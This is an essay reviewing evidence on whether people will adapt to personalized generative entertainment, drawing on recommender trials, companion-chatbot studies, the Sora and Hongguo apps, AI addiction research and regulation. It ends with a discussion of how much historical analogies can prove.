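| A model that also responds during use | A companion chatbot | The delay between a reaction and new content |

Abels, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *The Governance & Behavioral Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Hypercustomization Capabilities*, regard generation as a new level of customization beyond that of social media algorithms. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *NextAds*, a proposal for personalized video advertising, express the difference mathematically. A system that selects picks the video that works best on a particular viewer from a pool of finished ones. A system that generates picks from all possible videos, including those in the pool, so the best possible video must be at least as good for that viewer as the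 best finished one. This is true by definition, but it doesn't establish how much better the best possible video would be, or whether a model could find it.

### The "digital heroin" argument

The most alarming case that this will differ in kind from earlier media comes from Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, a position paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They warn of "digital heroin". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

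1. Feeds that choose each item to hold attention are already addictive.
2. AI models will soon generate content, including video, well enough and fast enough to respond to a user within seconds.
3. Companies will be able to tune that content to each user's reactions, perhaps down to pauses, rewinds and where the person is looking.
4. Companies that profit from engagement will tune it for engagement.
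5. The result will be far more compulsive use than any earlier medium produced.
6. That use will damage mental health, cognitive development and social stability, with adolescents among the most at risk.

They conclude that governments should regulate such systems somewhat like addictive substances, especially for minors. Their proposals include a legal category of "Designated Addictive Systems", audits, age-based protections and designs that deliberately make the systems harder to keep using.

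Evidence supports at least a weaker form of the claim about feeds. Allcott and colleagues found that people use social media more than they plan to. The claim about incentives also has some support. Netflix trains its recommendation software on data such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, which it treats as signs of whether a subscriber will stay. But incentives will differ between companies. Each extra hour of generated video adds computing costs, so a service with a flat subscription could lose money on its heaviest users, while one that sells advertisements could gain from them.

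The paper's other claims were predictions when it came out. Chatbots already respond within seconds, and AI video has been getting faster and better, so the technical predictions seem likely enough to hold. The whole argument depends on the prediction about compulsive use, which is much less certain.

*AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, sets out the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's argument that AI video could be more absorbing than TikTok. TikTok has to wait for people to make videos, then guess from clues such as watch time which ones a viewer will like. An AI video platform could cheaply make as many as it needed and adjust them directly toward whatever the viewer responded to. In the newsletter's scenario, children watch for 12 hours a day instead of three. Karpathy's point about the method is sound, but the 12 hours is a guess,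 because being able to adjust videos to a viewer's responses doesn't show how much longer people would watch.

A sharp rise in use would not necessarily cause harm. On Pondering AI's *Regulating Addictive AI with Robert Mahari*, Mahari points out that definitions of addiction usually require both recurring behavior and negative consequences. He finds it fairly easy to see how personalized content could produce the recurring behavior, and he worries that, as a consequence, some people might become less able to relate to others. In Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), a researcher says their team sees strong evidence that generative AI has addictive properties, but concedes that the science is unsettled and that some experts prefer the term "problematic use".

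Other writers doubt that generative AI is such a break with the past. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) calls it "more of an evolution than a revolution", and groups chatbots with search engines and social media as platforms that use algorithms to decide what people see. *Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024) compares the features of generative AI and social media and finds mostly differences of degree. Both works are about how to regulate AI, and may well be right for that purpose. But a difference of degree can still change how people fare, as it does between beer and spirits. And if generative entertainment turns out to be a stronger version of the social media feed, that is not very reassuring, since people have not clearly adapted to the feed.

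### What better selection does to use

Nobody can yet measure how fully responsive video affects people over years, but companies have measured the effects of making a feed more personal. If personalization is as powerful as Khraishi and colleagues fear, the companies' results should show some sign of it.

Ranking the feed at all has the largest effect on time spent. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first, for three months around the 2020 US election. People who kept the usual Facebook feed spent 73% more time on the site than the average American user, compared with 37% more for people with the chronological feed. The chronological feed cut their time by about a fifth (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). On Instagram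 the cut was about a tenth.

Improving recommendations seems to matter less once they are already decent. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model of what two million American Netflix subscribers chose to watch each day, and used it to simulate worse recommendations. Engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix picked recommendations at random, and by 12% if it showed everyone the most popular titles. It would fall by only 4% if Netflix went back to matrix factorization, the method it used about ten years earlier, which infers a person's taste from patterns in what many people watch.

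Simulations by researchers whom Netflix employed or paid suggest that people would watch 84% as much as they do now if recommendations were random. They could still search for a program or continue a series they had started. The simulations may understate the long-run effect, because subscribers who kept getting bad suggestions might eventually cancel. But the researchers also checked the model against a real experiment that changed how prominent different kinds of title were. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead matched the results fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86.

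A later study, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), analyzed a Netflix trial with more than 8.5 million subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group got every improvement that Netflix made to its recommendations, while the other kept the old version. The improvements raised viewing time by 0.37%, or about 27 seconds a day for someone who watches two hours, and raised the number of days on which people watched anything by 0.21%.

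If Netflix gained another 0.21% every two months for ten years, the total gain would be about 13%. But the simulation suggests that the past ten years of progress added only about 4%. Either Netflix is improving faster than it used to, or one of the estimates is off. Both totals are far below the fourfold increase in viewing imagined in The Algorithmic Bridge.

Other companies report gains of a similar size. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a video platform with billions of users, in which an AI model used people's viewing histories to describe their interests and suggest new topics they might like. In a survey, 71% of respondents said they were strongly interested in more videos on the topic the model had named. But in a live trial of more than 30 days, the system raised watch time by only 0.04%, which is less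 than two seconds a day for someone who watches an hour a day. According to TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram*, Meta told investors in 2026 that its largest update yet to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, had increased visits to the app by 0.15%. Meta was trying to impress those investors, so it probably chose a favorable figure.

A recommender can also adjust for boredom. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, designed one to suggest things people are curious about, on the theory that people become curious when they know something about a subject and notice what they are missing. The system also tracks how much novelty a person has recently got used to and adjusts the novelty of its recommendations accordingly. In a trial at a large Asian video platform, it increased clicks, views and time spent, with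 larger gains among people with longer viewing histories.

A short-video platform's campaign to get people to watch less had the opposite effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that the platform promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed, showing the clips to a randomly chosen group between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and total use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

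Luo and colleagues think that the feed had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, and that it showed them too few to collect data that would reveal this. The campaign supplied that data, and the feed kept recommending similar videos afterwards. If they are right, a feed can be much less engaging than it could be without anyone at the company knowing, and one week's accident can raise engagement more than months of engineering. The result is also a warning to anyone who expects institutions to adjust, since an attempt to reduce use gave the feed data on how to increase it.

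### Content that adapts or learns from clicks

Selection trials leave the content itself alone. A few experiments have changed the content, and their effects are larger, though they measure different things.

*Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example from a mobile puzzle game by Electronic Arts. The researchers modeled a player's progress as a series of states, each defined by the current level and the number of attempts at it. After each attempt, the player might move up, try again or quit, with probabilities that depended on the level's difficulty. The software set the difficulty in each state to maximize the expected number of rounds played before quitting. This increased engagement by up to 9%, with no clear effect on spending.

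A gain of that size can come from a small change in behavior. If a player has a 5% chance of quitting after each round, the average player lasts 20 rounds (1 divided by 0.05). Cutting the chance to 4.6% raises the average to nearly 22, about 9% more. Human designers made the puzzles, so the software could make a level easier but could not invent a new kind of game.

Advertising gives the clearest example of a content generator trained on people's reactions. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write ads, using records of which past ads had attracted clicks. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, they compared it with a model that had only learned to imitate good examples. Advertisers who used the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view. If 30 of every 1,000 views led to a click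 with the older model, about 32 would with the new one.

This shows that training on engagement works, at least for a sentence or two of text. But the model did not write for individual viewers, and clicking on an advertisement is very different from spending an evening watching a screen. Xu and colleagues have so far offered demonstrations and small benchmarks of personalized video, using existing records of people's tastes and some simulated users. Nobody seems to have published a large trial measuring how long people kept coming back to stories or films made for them individually.

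### Limited stock or unpredictable taste

Two explanations seem plausible for why better selection adds so little, and they lead to different predictions about generative entertainment. The software may already choose nearly the best title in the catalog, in which case the catalog is the limit and generation would remove it. Or many titles may suit a person about equally well on a given evening, and which one they enjoy most may depend on mood, company and other things that software can't detect. In that case, generation would help much less.

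A simple calculation separates the two. Suppose a viewer's enjoyment of the *N* titles in a catalog follows a bell curve, and software picks the title with the highest predicted enjoyment. On average, the viewer will enjoy that title *r* × *M* standard deviations more than a random one. Here *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual enjoyment, and *M* is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of *N* random draws from a bell curve typically lies. For 7,000 titles *M* is about 3.8, and for 7 million it is about 5.2.

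| Titles to choose from | Weak prediction (*r* = 0.3) | Better prediction (*r* = 0.6) | Perfect prediction (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 7 million | 1.6 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Having a thousand times as many titles raises the gain by about 40%, but doubling the accuracy of the predictions doubles it. If the 7 million titles were generated and on average one standard deviation less enjoyable than the human-made ones, the viewer with weak predictions would be better off with the original 7,000 (1.1 against 0.6). With perfect predictions, the viewer would still be better off with the generated titles (4.2 against 3.8).

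So an endless supply matters less than how well a system can predict what one person will like. Zielnicki and colleagues mention that features such as cast and genre have predicted demand for films relatively poorly. This is a problem for anyone who wants to generate a film that one particular viewer will love, because a new film has no record of who enjoyed it, so the system has to rely on the film's features.

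Taste is partly predictable, though. Zielnicki and colleagues found that people to whom Netflix recommends a title are much more likely to watch it than average subscribers who don't get the recommendation. About half of the difference exists because they were already more inclined to watch it, and only 7% comes from the effect that a recommendation has on anyone. The other 42% arises because the recommendation works better on these people than it would on others, so Netflix evidently knows something about them. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, people were 13.6% more likely to watch a video they were shown if it was on a new topic the model had suggested than if it was on one of their known interests.

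Those videos already existed, and so did the kind of celebrity clip that kept people up at night. Both results suggest that feeds fall short more because they fail to identify what people want than because nobody has made it. This supports the view that generation alone will add little.

However, generation may also improve the predictions. A feed can learn that someone stopped watching a thriller halfway through, but not whether the plot, the pace or the lead actor was the reason, because it can't change one and keep the others the same. A generative model could make the same scene with a faster pace and test whether the viewer keeps watching. Each viewing would then be a small experiment, and the sleep campaign shows how much a feed can learn from even an unintended one. I think this ability to experiment is a better reason than the size of the supply to expect generated entertainment to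 be unusually absorbing. It is still a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that such experiments would lead to large gains for the same viewer.

### Obstacles to tuning content for one person

Experiments on one person take a long time. Suppose someone finishes half of the videos they start, and a new style would raise that to 55%. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need to show them about 1,600 videos in each style to be fairly sure of detecting the difference. A person who watches 100 short videos a day would get through all 3,200 in about a month, but someone who watches two hour-long shows a day would need more than four years.

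A company doesn't need that much certainty, since it can show more of whatever seems to be working. It can also pool what it learns from similar people, but pooling works best for tastes that many people share. In the Netflix trial, better software moved viewers from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, but hardly affected the least popular half of the catalog, where there was too little data. There is even less data about a show made for one person, because nobody else watches it. Short videos and chat get a reaction every few seconds, so they are likely to become finely tuned to individuals long before hour-long dramas do.

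Cost is another obstacle, though probably a temporary one. Wang and colleagues found that a larger model produced more creative suggestions, but they used a smaller one because the larger one cost more and took longer. Even with the smaller model, the system prepared its description of a person's interests in the background, for use on a later visit. Those descriptions were a few lines of text, and generating video takes far more computing.

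People also want to watch what others are watching. Aridor and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and others, in which hit songs became bigger hits when listeners were told how popular each song was. Some listeners may have taken popularity as a sign of quality, while others may have wanted to hear what everyone else was hearing. A show made for one person has no popularity to signal its quality, and its viewer can describe last night's episode at work but can't discuss it with anyone who has seen it. People can share generated clips, as they did on Sora, but a clip that millions of people watch is a shared work again. The lack of a shared audience matters less for a companion chatbot, since people don't expect others to have had the same conversation.

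A company may also tune its content to the wrong measure. Clicks are easy to count, but a model trained on them may favor content that looks better than it is, and disappointed users may leave. The Netflix trial offers weak evidence of this. Subscribers with the newer recommendations started more titles and found more that they liked, but they gave a thumbs-up to a slightly smaller share of what they watched, perhaps because they could have done without some of the extra titles. Companies know about the problem and increasingly try to predict whether people will still be using the service months later. Long-term use is harder to learn from than clicks, because the result takes months to observe, and by then the user has seen thousands of other things. It also doesn't guarantee that users are better off, since people who can't stop will keep using the service too.

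A better trial would measure the effect of responsiveness directly. Researchers could give half of the participants videos that a model makes in response to their own reactions, and show each of the others what one member of the first group saw. The videos would be equally new and polished for both groups, but tuned only to the first. If, after several months, the first group watched no more than the second and found it no harder to stop, the comparison with older media would look much stronger. If the first group watched twice as much, the history of radio and television would be a poor guide to what to expect.

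## How people have used generative entertainment so far

Nobody seems to have run such a trial with video. The evidence is better for conversation, because several research groups have had people talk to chatbots for weeks and recorded how their enjoyment, attachment and health changed. Companion chatbots are also the hardest case for the argument that people will adapt.

### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

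For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults, a sample that matched the census, to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About nine in ten finished. The researchers started with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and changed its manner with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes. Adding the vector made the model warm, jokey and inclined to claim feelings of its own, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers made five versions by adding or subtracting different amounts, and randomly assigned each participant to one. They also randomly assigned whether participants talked about personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on their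 earlier chats.

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was on a scale from 0 to 100. The warm versions led the cold ones by 11 points in the first session but by only 4 in the twentieth. Slightly more than half of this change came from people getting to like the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points a session. The rest was habituation to the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session. That adds up to only about three points in a month, which suggests at most very mild boredom.

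Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress. It was 6 points higher with the warm models and rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, slightly faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily chats, so it may have been a reaction to the approaching end more than a steadily growing bond. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood by the model. Yet those who had talked to a warm model were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. A single conversation with a warm model had no such effect a month later.

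At the end of the study, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. People in a parallel study who had talked to the AI only once were about half as likely to say goodbye. But participants said goodbye to cold models about as often as to warm ones, so some may just have been polite.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the model and their wanting of it rose or fell, using separation distress to measure wanting. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, the pattern that Robinson and Berridge's theory associates with addiction.

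The 23% figure covers the whole sample, including people who talked to the coldest model. People were grouped by the direction in which two measures moved, and about a quarter would fall into each group if both measures moved at random. Comparing the versions of the model is more informative, because people were assigned to them at random. For every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, an increase of roughly 4 percentage points. When people also talked about personal matters, it was about one more in every 11. A chatbot's warmth therefore does seem to lead a few people to want more of something they enjoy less. This is far from a diagnosis, because people could show the pattern without neglecting work or family.

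Emotional health did not differ between people with warm and cold models, give or take about 0.05 standard deviations, and the difference in social health was also too small to distinguish from zero. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm model, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the political conversations did some good and the personal ones did no direct harm.

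Giving the model a memory, which is one way to personalize it, had almost no effect on how engaging participants found it or on their health, although it made the model seem a little more like a friend. Participants did notice the difference. They rated the model's ability to remember them at 84 out of 100 when it had a memory and 33 when it did not. Over the month, a friendly manner mattered much more than knowing about the user, and warmer models seemed more personalized even to people whose model had no memory. But this was a weak form of personalization, because the model could recall past chats but nobody was using them to work out what would keep a particular person talking.

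People preferred the moderately warm version, and the warmest one put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models had been getting warmer, but that the typical 2025 model was still a little cooler than the version people liked best. A company that made its chatbot somewhat warmer would therefore probably gain both engagement and attachment, but it could make the chatbot too warm.

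The trial's results are hard to extend to people who choose to use companion apps. Ten minutes a day is very little, and Llama-3.1 dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current models. Longer sessions with a better model might produce stronger attachment. But participants talked to the AI because the study asked them to, and many might otherwise have stopped once the novelty wore off.

### What people do when the study ends

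A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), tested whether people continued once they were free to stop. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play New York Times word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Four weeks after that, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Only 14 of the chatbot users (22%) had continued after the study, compared with 40 of the word game players (62%). By the time of the survey, 6 people were still using the chatbot and 26 were still playing the games.

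Wordle gives everyone the same single puzzle each day, so it is neither personalized nor endless. Yet far more participants kept using it than kept using Replika, a chatbot that would talk about anything for as long as they liked. This is good evidence that responsive content does not capture most people who try it. It is weaker evidence about lonely people who seek out a companion, because the Replika participants had not chosen the app and some of the Wordle participants may already have liked word games.

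In a trial that 155 people finished, the chatbot Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, though a trial of that size could easily have missed a small effect. People who began with a stronger desire for company tended to see Replika as more humanlike. Those who saw it that way also reported bigger effects on their relationships, mostly positive.

People seem to have tired more easily of older chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study in which 118 people had seven short conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot that relied on hand-written rules. The participants became less attracted to it and less open with it. In a five-week study from 2025, people who chatted daily with modern AI models became more attached to them, though not more dependent. Kommers and Holtzman cite another five-week result, in which people's motivation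 to use AI for entertainment rose by about 30% before levelling off. Their motivation to use it for practical tasks levelled off sooner, after rising by about 20%.

### A year on Character.AI

The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 American adults who had already used Character.AI for more than a month, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108 (25%) had stopped. Among the 331 who had not, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. The people who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were the most likely to still be using them. We would expect this if casual users get bored first and the heaviest users last.

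People who stayed more engaged with chatbots had lower well-being at the end of the year, even after the researchers accounted for their well-being at the start. The link was tiny. Initial use that was one standard deviation more intense was associated, through continued engagement, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower, and there was no significant direct link between initial use and later well-being. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which could explain why they felt worse. But the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell which came first. People may well turn to chatbots because they already have less company, for example after their friends move away.

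Another problem is that people who had used chatbots heavily at the start were less likely to return for the second survey. Most of the missing participants had left the website through which Zhang and colleagues recruited them, a reason with no obvious connection to chatbots. The researchers adjusted statistically for the uneven dropout, but couldn't adjust for anything they had not measured.

In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and MIT published two linked studies of ChatGPT. In one, a trial, 981 people used it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to type or use one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Guingrich and Graziano report that participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also saw slightly less of other people. Those who spent longer with ChatGPT tended to be lonelier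 and more dependent on it, though these links were also small. The other study analyzed millions of ChatGPT conversations. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, summarize the two studies as linking heavier use to loneliness, emotional dependence and less time with people offline.

Each study supports causal claims only about what the researchers assigned at random.

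| Study | Random comparisons | Comparisons that were not random |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm and cold models; personal and political topics; memory and no memory | A month of use and a single conversation |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | People who saw Replika as more or less humanlike |
| OpenAI and MIT trial | Typing and two kinds of voice; three kinds of topic | Heavy and light users; the start and end of the month |
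| Zhang and colleagues | None | More and less engaged users |

The most worrying results about loneliness and well-being all come from the right-hand column. When people were randomly assigned to a warm model, a cold one or a word game, the groups' social lives were much the same after three or four weeks. This is reassuring about short-term use by ordinary adults, but it doesn't show whether years of heavy use make people lonely. Nobody has randomly assigned people to use that heavy and prolonged, and for ethical reasons nobody is likely to.

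*Interpersonalized Affordances* (2026) gives some idea of how people's use of AI companions changes over the years. Eom and Renner interviewed 20 people from Reddit forums on the subject, including one who had used companions for five years. Some had come to use their companions more, some used them about as much as before, and some had drifted away as their needs changed. One person used a companion heavily for a limited time, talking to it at 2 a.m. about worries too repetitive to bring to friends, until the worry "gets out of my system". Forum members are enthusiasts, though, so the interviews can't show how common each pattern is.

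Attachment may also not depend much on the particular product. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions. If users can transfer their feelings this easily, a fall in the use of one companion app may only mean that people have moved to another.

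### Sora's fall and Hongguo's rise

The best-known failure outside the laboratory is Sora, an app OpenAI released in September 2025 that let people make short AI videos, including videos of themselves, and scroll through everyone else's. It topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*, monthly downloads then fell from 3.2 million in November to 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* puts the November peak at about 3.3 million. IBTimes UK reports that monthly downloads had fallen to about 1.1 million by February. In March, OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

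This could be a case of quick adaptation, in which people tried an endless supply of AI video and got bored. Downloads are a poor measure of that because they count only new users and fall once most curious people have tried an app. The number of daily users is a better measure, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that it peaked at about a million soon after the launch and then dropped by more than half.

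The closure may have had more to do with cost. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. Estimates of the cost range from losses of about $1 million a day to Sacra's figure of $15 million a day spent on generating video. At either cost, OpenAI might have closed even a more popular app. But the number of users fell before the company announced the closure, so cost does not explain why people left, unless limits on how many clips they could make put them off.

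Sora's decline doesn't show that people were tired of AI video in general. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) reports that Kling, a Chinese app for making AI videos, averaged 7.8 million monthly users in March, compared with Sora's 4.7 million. People could also watch AI clips on Instagram and TikTok, where their friends already were.

AI video has found a mass audience in China. Hongguo, an app from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, shows short dramas in episodes of a minute or two. *Hongguo is booming. What does that mean for Douyin?* (Lucia, 2026) reports that the app had 430 million users in September 2026, making it ByteDance's second-largest in China. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Short Drama Platform Hongguo Becomes China's Fourth-Largest App* ranks it fourth in the country by time spent per user. *5个人里4个在看AI内容* (2026), an article on the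 Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relays a report that Hongguo's users spent more time watching AI-made dramas than live-action ones in the first half of 2026.

Other figures are hard to reconcile with that one. Xu (2026), in *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year*, cites an industry guide in which AI dramas made up over 95% of new titles in China in the first quarter of 2026 but only 4% of "core plays", a term that neither Xu nor the guide defines. The two figures cover different periods, and the earlier one counts hours on a single app while the guide counts plays across the industry. They may also classify animation differently. Two in five Hongguo users reportedly watch AI dramas that look like live action and two in five watch 3D animation, so a count that left out animation would miss much of the audience. I think AI dramas probably have a large and growing share of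 viewing on Hongguo, but the claim that they have overtaken live action rests on one report that cites no data.

Few AI-made micro-dramas have become hits, despite the enormous supply. China released 490,000 of them in the first nine months of 2026, about 15 times as many as in all of 2025, and one executive estimated that about 0.5% were hits, according to People's Daily Online's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026). Xu gives a similar rate for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where 1,055 of 221,900 new AI and comic dramas passed 100 million plays.

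One successful AI short drama was *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, about a modern military unit that lands in medieval China with dwindling ammunition. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) describes its six-person team, which includes a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker. The series began in August and had reached 1,000 episodes by November. The team can release 100 episodes a week and uses viewers' reactions to improve later ones. Radio writers also learned from their audiences, but few could have applied what they learned to 100 new episodes within a week.

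People return to Hongguo mostly for familiar reasons. Lucia credits free access, continuing stories, recurring characters and cliffhangers, all of which radio serials had in the 1930s. Sora offered endless novelty and let users star in clips, but it had no continuing stories. The two apps also differed in price, country and competition, so the comparison can't prove that stories matter more than novelty. Neither app tailored its videos to each viewer. Sora users could request a clip to their own taste, but the feed showed them clips that many other people also saw, and a Hongguo drama is the same for everyone who watches it. Hongguo is therefore evidence that AI can make popular entertainment of the old kind. The fear that content made for one person will be much harder to resist has not been tested.

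### How much the young use it

American teenagers took up AI companions quickly. Kommers and Holtzman cite a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the nonprofit Common Sense Media. It found that 73% had used an AI companion and just over half used one at least a few times a month. The most common reason they gave, at 30%, was that it was entertaining. In a British survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17, 58% of those aged 9 to 12 had used an AI chatbot, although the services require users to be at least 13. A quarter of all the children surveyed said they used chatbots just for fun or escapism, including games and role-play. An August 2025 estimate put Character.AI's audience at 20 to 28 million monthly users, about 53% of them under 25.

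Adults seem to use AI for company less often. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, not a dedicated companion app. These surveys can't show whether use is levelling off, because their questions and age groups differ.

### The dispute over "AI addiction"

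Researchers have begun to measure AI addiction in much the same way as Kimberly Young measured internet addiction in the 1990s, and they have met the same objections. By 2025 they had developed at least four questionnaires intended to measure it. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues reviewed this work that year and warned against calling heavy use of AI an addiction. They thought researchers were treating ordinary behavior as an illness, which could also make real addictions seem trivial.

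Sun and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They say earlier questionnaires assumed addiction from the start and were poorly tested, often on too few people. They prefer the term "problematic use". They built a nine-question scale from surveys of 1,508 people in China and the United States, then checked it on another 1,426. Between 5% and 10% of respondents fell into a problematic group. People in this group tended to be distressed and have trouble in daily life, and the researchers compare them to gamers who play to escape bad feelings.

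That comparison needs caution because the scale uses the nine American criteria for internet gaming disorder. If researchers ask about AI in the terms used for gaming, the answers are likely to look like gaming disorder. Sun and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which people with mental health problems were more likely to become dependent on AI if they used it to escape or for company. The study did not find the same link for entertainment. If that holds up, AI friends are a greater risk than AI stories and videos.

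By contrast, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that addiction is a serious risk of AI that the industry has overlooked. They searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only ten on harm to people's thinking or mental health, and just two on addiction. They want companies to design assistants that encourage people to disengage, and governments to regulate, since companies have little financial reason to do this themselves. Their count shows that AI researchers have neglected the question, but it doesn't measure how many people are addicted, which could be a small number.

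Much of the dispute would matter less if researchers measured harm directly. A doctor needs to know whether a patient is losing sleep, friends or a job, and whether the chatbot is the cause. Most of these questionnaires can't establish the cause, however carefully they are worded.

### Rules for companion chatbots

Governments have moved faster than they did with social media, partly because of lawsuits over the deaths of young users. In October 2025 California passed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots and took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours.

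China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI that imitates a human personality. The draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and required companies to step in when users showed signs of dependence. *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots* reports that the two companies, among the country's largest technology firms, have since cracked down on such products. For AI dramas, officials are more concerned with quality. Xu describes a labeling rule that took effect in September 2026, the removal of 68,000 titles by mid-month, and an instruction that a person must review every title before release.

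Nobody has yet shown that the companion rules reduce harm, and the time limits may miss much of the problem. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues talked for at most ten minutes a day, too little to trigger a two-hour or three-hour reminder, yet the warm models still increased their attachment. The Chinese requirement to act on signs of dependence addresses the problem more directly, but a company would first have to recognize those signs. Regulators could instead limit how strongly a chatbot presents itself as a friend. Companies would be harder to persuade to accept that limit, because participants liked the moderately warm version best, and it also increased their attachment the most.

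## How much a historical analogy can prove

The chatbot studies lasted from a few weeks to a year, which is too short to show whether people adapt to generative entertainment over the long run. For now, forecasts have to rely mostly on evidence from earlier media.

### What makes an analogy strong

In *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013), Paul Bartha describes the usual form of an argument from analogy. Two things are alike in some known respects, one has a further feature, and so the other probably has it too. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they go around the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The adaptation argument has the same form. Novels, radio and chatbots were all new, absorbing and worrying to parents, and people adapted to the first two, so they will probably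 adapt to chatbots too.

Bartha points out that many similarities in an analogy are irrelevant, though textbooks often advise counting them. For example, being the same color, among swans, follows the same logical rules as being the same length, among line segments. Swans of the same color tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so.

A similarity between two cases can even weaken an argument by analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but cold is bad for life, so ancient Mars is more likely to have had it. Similarly, a companion chatbot has a lot in common with a social media feed. This makes the chatbot more like earlier media, but it hardly supports the prediction that people will adapt, because they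 still use feeds more than they plan to.

Bartha proposes two tests for an analogy instead of counting similarities. First, in the familiar case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the feature being inferred. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

The fact that radio and generative entertainment were both new, absorbing and worrying to parents does not show that people will adapt to the second, because those features did not cause people to adapt to radio. A defender of the adaptation argument has to identify what did, and then check whether it is present in generative entertainment. If people adapted because a fixed work ends and grows stale, that cause may be missing from the new medium. If they adapted because work, school and sleep limit the time anyone can spend on entertainment,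 those limits will still apply.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same relations hold among different things, whether or not the things look alike. A chatbot therefore doesn't have to resemble a radio for the analogy to hold, provided that it affects people's time, friendships and self-control in the same way.

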